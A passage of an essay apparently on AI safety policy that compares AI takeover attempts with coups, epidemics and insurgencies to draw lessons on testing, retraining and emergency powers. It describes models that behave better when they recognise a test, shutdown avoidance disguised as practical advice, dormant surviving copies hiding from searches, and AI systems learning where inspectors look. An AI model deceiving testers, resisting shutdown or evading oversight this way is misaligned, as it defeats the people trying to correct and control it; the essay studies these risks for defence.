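Researchers can study hundreds of failed coups, but no failed AI takeover is known, so nobody can estimate from experience how often attempts would occur or how often a second would follow the first. *Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that different kinds of AI catastrophe may each have their own distribution of losses, with unknown averages, spreads and extremes. A few years without an attempt would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an attempt were 50 per cent each year, four years in a row without one would still occur one time in 16.

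We should therefore not apply numbers from coups to AI. For example, we cannot use the size of the rise in personalization after failed coups to predict how much power a president would gain after an AI takeover attempt. Evidence about how officials use emergency powers or treat inquiries applies better, because the officials would be human in both cases.

### What people can do to a model but not to an officer

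Some differences favour humans. A government cannot copy an officer and watch what he does in hundreds of staged coups, but a developer can do this with a model. If the model would attack in 1 per cent of these tests, 100 independent runs would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing it, and 500 runs a 99 per cent chance. The developer can also retrain the model or go back to a version saved before the problem appeared. Redwood Research adds that a model forgets a negotiation by default, while humans keep whatever they learned from it.

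These advantages depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. In one condition of *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, researchers told the models that the situation was a test. Claude Opus 4 behaved much as before, R1 misbehaved somewhat less, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved as much as it did when an audit was very likely. A good result from a model like Sonnet 4 might show only that it had recognized the test.

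Testers also have to decide what counts as hostile behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines shutdown avoidance as arguing against the shutdown of an AI system with objections that sound practical, such as the risks of the transition or the loss of institutional memory, but serve to keep the system running. An honest adviser could raise the same objections, so one answer is weak evidence of shutdown avoidance. Testers would learn more by comparing the model's advice about replacing an AI system with its advice about replacing ordinary software in the same circumstances.

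Retraining may remove the behaviour that testers measure without removing the goal behind it. Restoring an earlier version does not help if that version already had the goal, and it cannot recall copies or undo damage to other systems. Redwood Research expects future tools to be much better at revealing what an early model was trying to do, which is another reason to keep a sealed copy to examine later.

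### Whose safety the research measures

Researchers usually judge coup-proofing by whether the ruler stays in power, but many of the rulers they study, such as Gaddafi in Libya and Nguema in Equatorial Guinea, deserved to lose it. Some of the failed coups would probably have brought something worse if they had succeeded, but others may have been missed chances to remove a tyrant. A measure that counts as successful because it kept such a ruler in power may have harmed nearly everyone else.

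Easton and Siverson's finding that harsh purges go with longer rule is therefore more useful as a warning about what leaders may be tempted to do than as a recommendation. A takeover by a misaligned AI system would threaten the whole population, so those resisting it would be far more justified than most dictators resisting a coup. But officials could use that justification to protect their own positions. Spain, Argentina and South Korea are better models than the larger group of dictatorships, because their people could still remove the government afterwards.

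The moral status of AI systems is a separate question. Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights on grounds of human safety and set aside whether the systems are conscious. If some AI systems can suffer, cruelty towards one to frighten others would be wrong for much the same reasons as cruelty towards prisoners. People would then be limited in how they could treat a defeated system, but they would not be obliged to let it rule.

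### Epidemics, insurgencies and industrial accidents

Epidemics are a better guide than coups to dealing with surviving copies of an AI. Health officials assume they have missed some cases, so they trace contacts and keep testing after the numbers fall. They declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the longest usual incubation period. An AI copy could stay dormant indefinitely, so no waiting period could give the same assurance. Unlike a virus, it could also study the search and choose a better hiding place.

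Insurgencies are a more useful comparison if the copies have human helpers. An insurgent group can lose every battle and still recover because sympathizers shelter and supply it, so governments try to cut off its support and offer terms to its followers. The comparison is weaker if the copies can rent machines from companies that don't know what they are hosting.

Industrial accident investigation is the best model for finding technical causes. Investigators study near misses as well as disasters and share what they learn with other companies. AI developers could do the same with incidents in which no system sought power. But an AI system, unlike a faulty valve, can learn where inspectors look, so a safeguard that works against accidents may fail against a system trying to evade it.

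Coups remain the best guide to what people in power do after defeating an attack from within. Epidemics can also lead to excessive emergency powers, as in Hungary in 2020, but a leader can less easily use an epidemic to accuse colleagues of treason.

| Difference | Lesson it weakens | Lesson it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| A system that stayed out may have revealed nothing | Those who did not join have shown some loyalty | Hidden opponents remain after a failure |
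| A system may have nothing to lose | Harsh punishment deters further attempts | Audits and restricted access make success less likely |
| Copies may act as one | Dividing plotters or winning over waverers defeats them | Separate controls force an attacker to break into more systems |
| Capability can grow sharply | A recent victory brings a period of safety | Systems should restart in stages, with new tests |
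| Weights can survive | A verdict or shutdown ends the danger | Emergency powers need fixed end dates |
| No base rate exists | Estimates from coups give the size of an effect | Officials tend to exploit emergencies |
| Developers can test and retrain models | Governments must guess at hidden loyalties | A suspect may behave well while someone is watching |
| Many surviving rulers harmed their people | Longer rule means success | Courts, elections and parliaments need protection from the government too |
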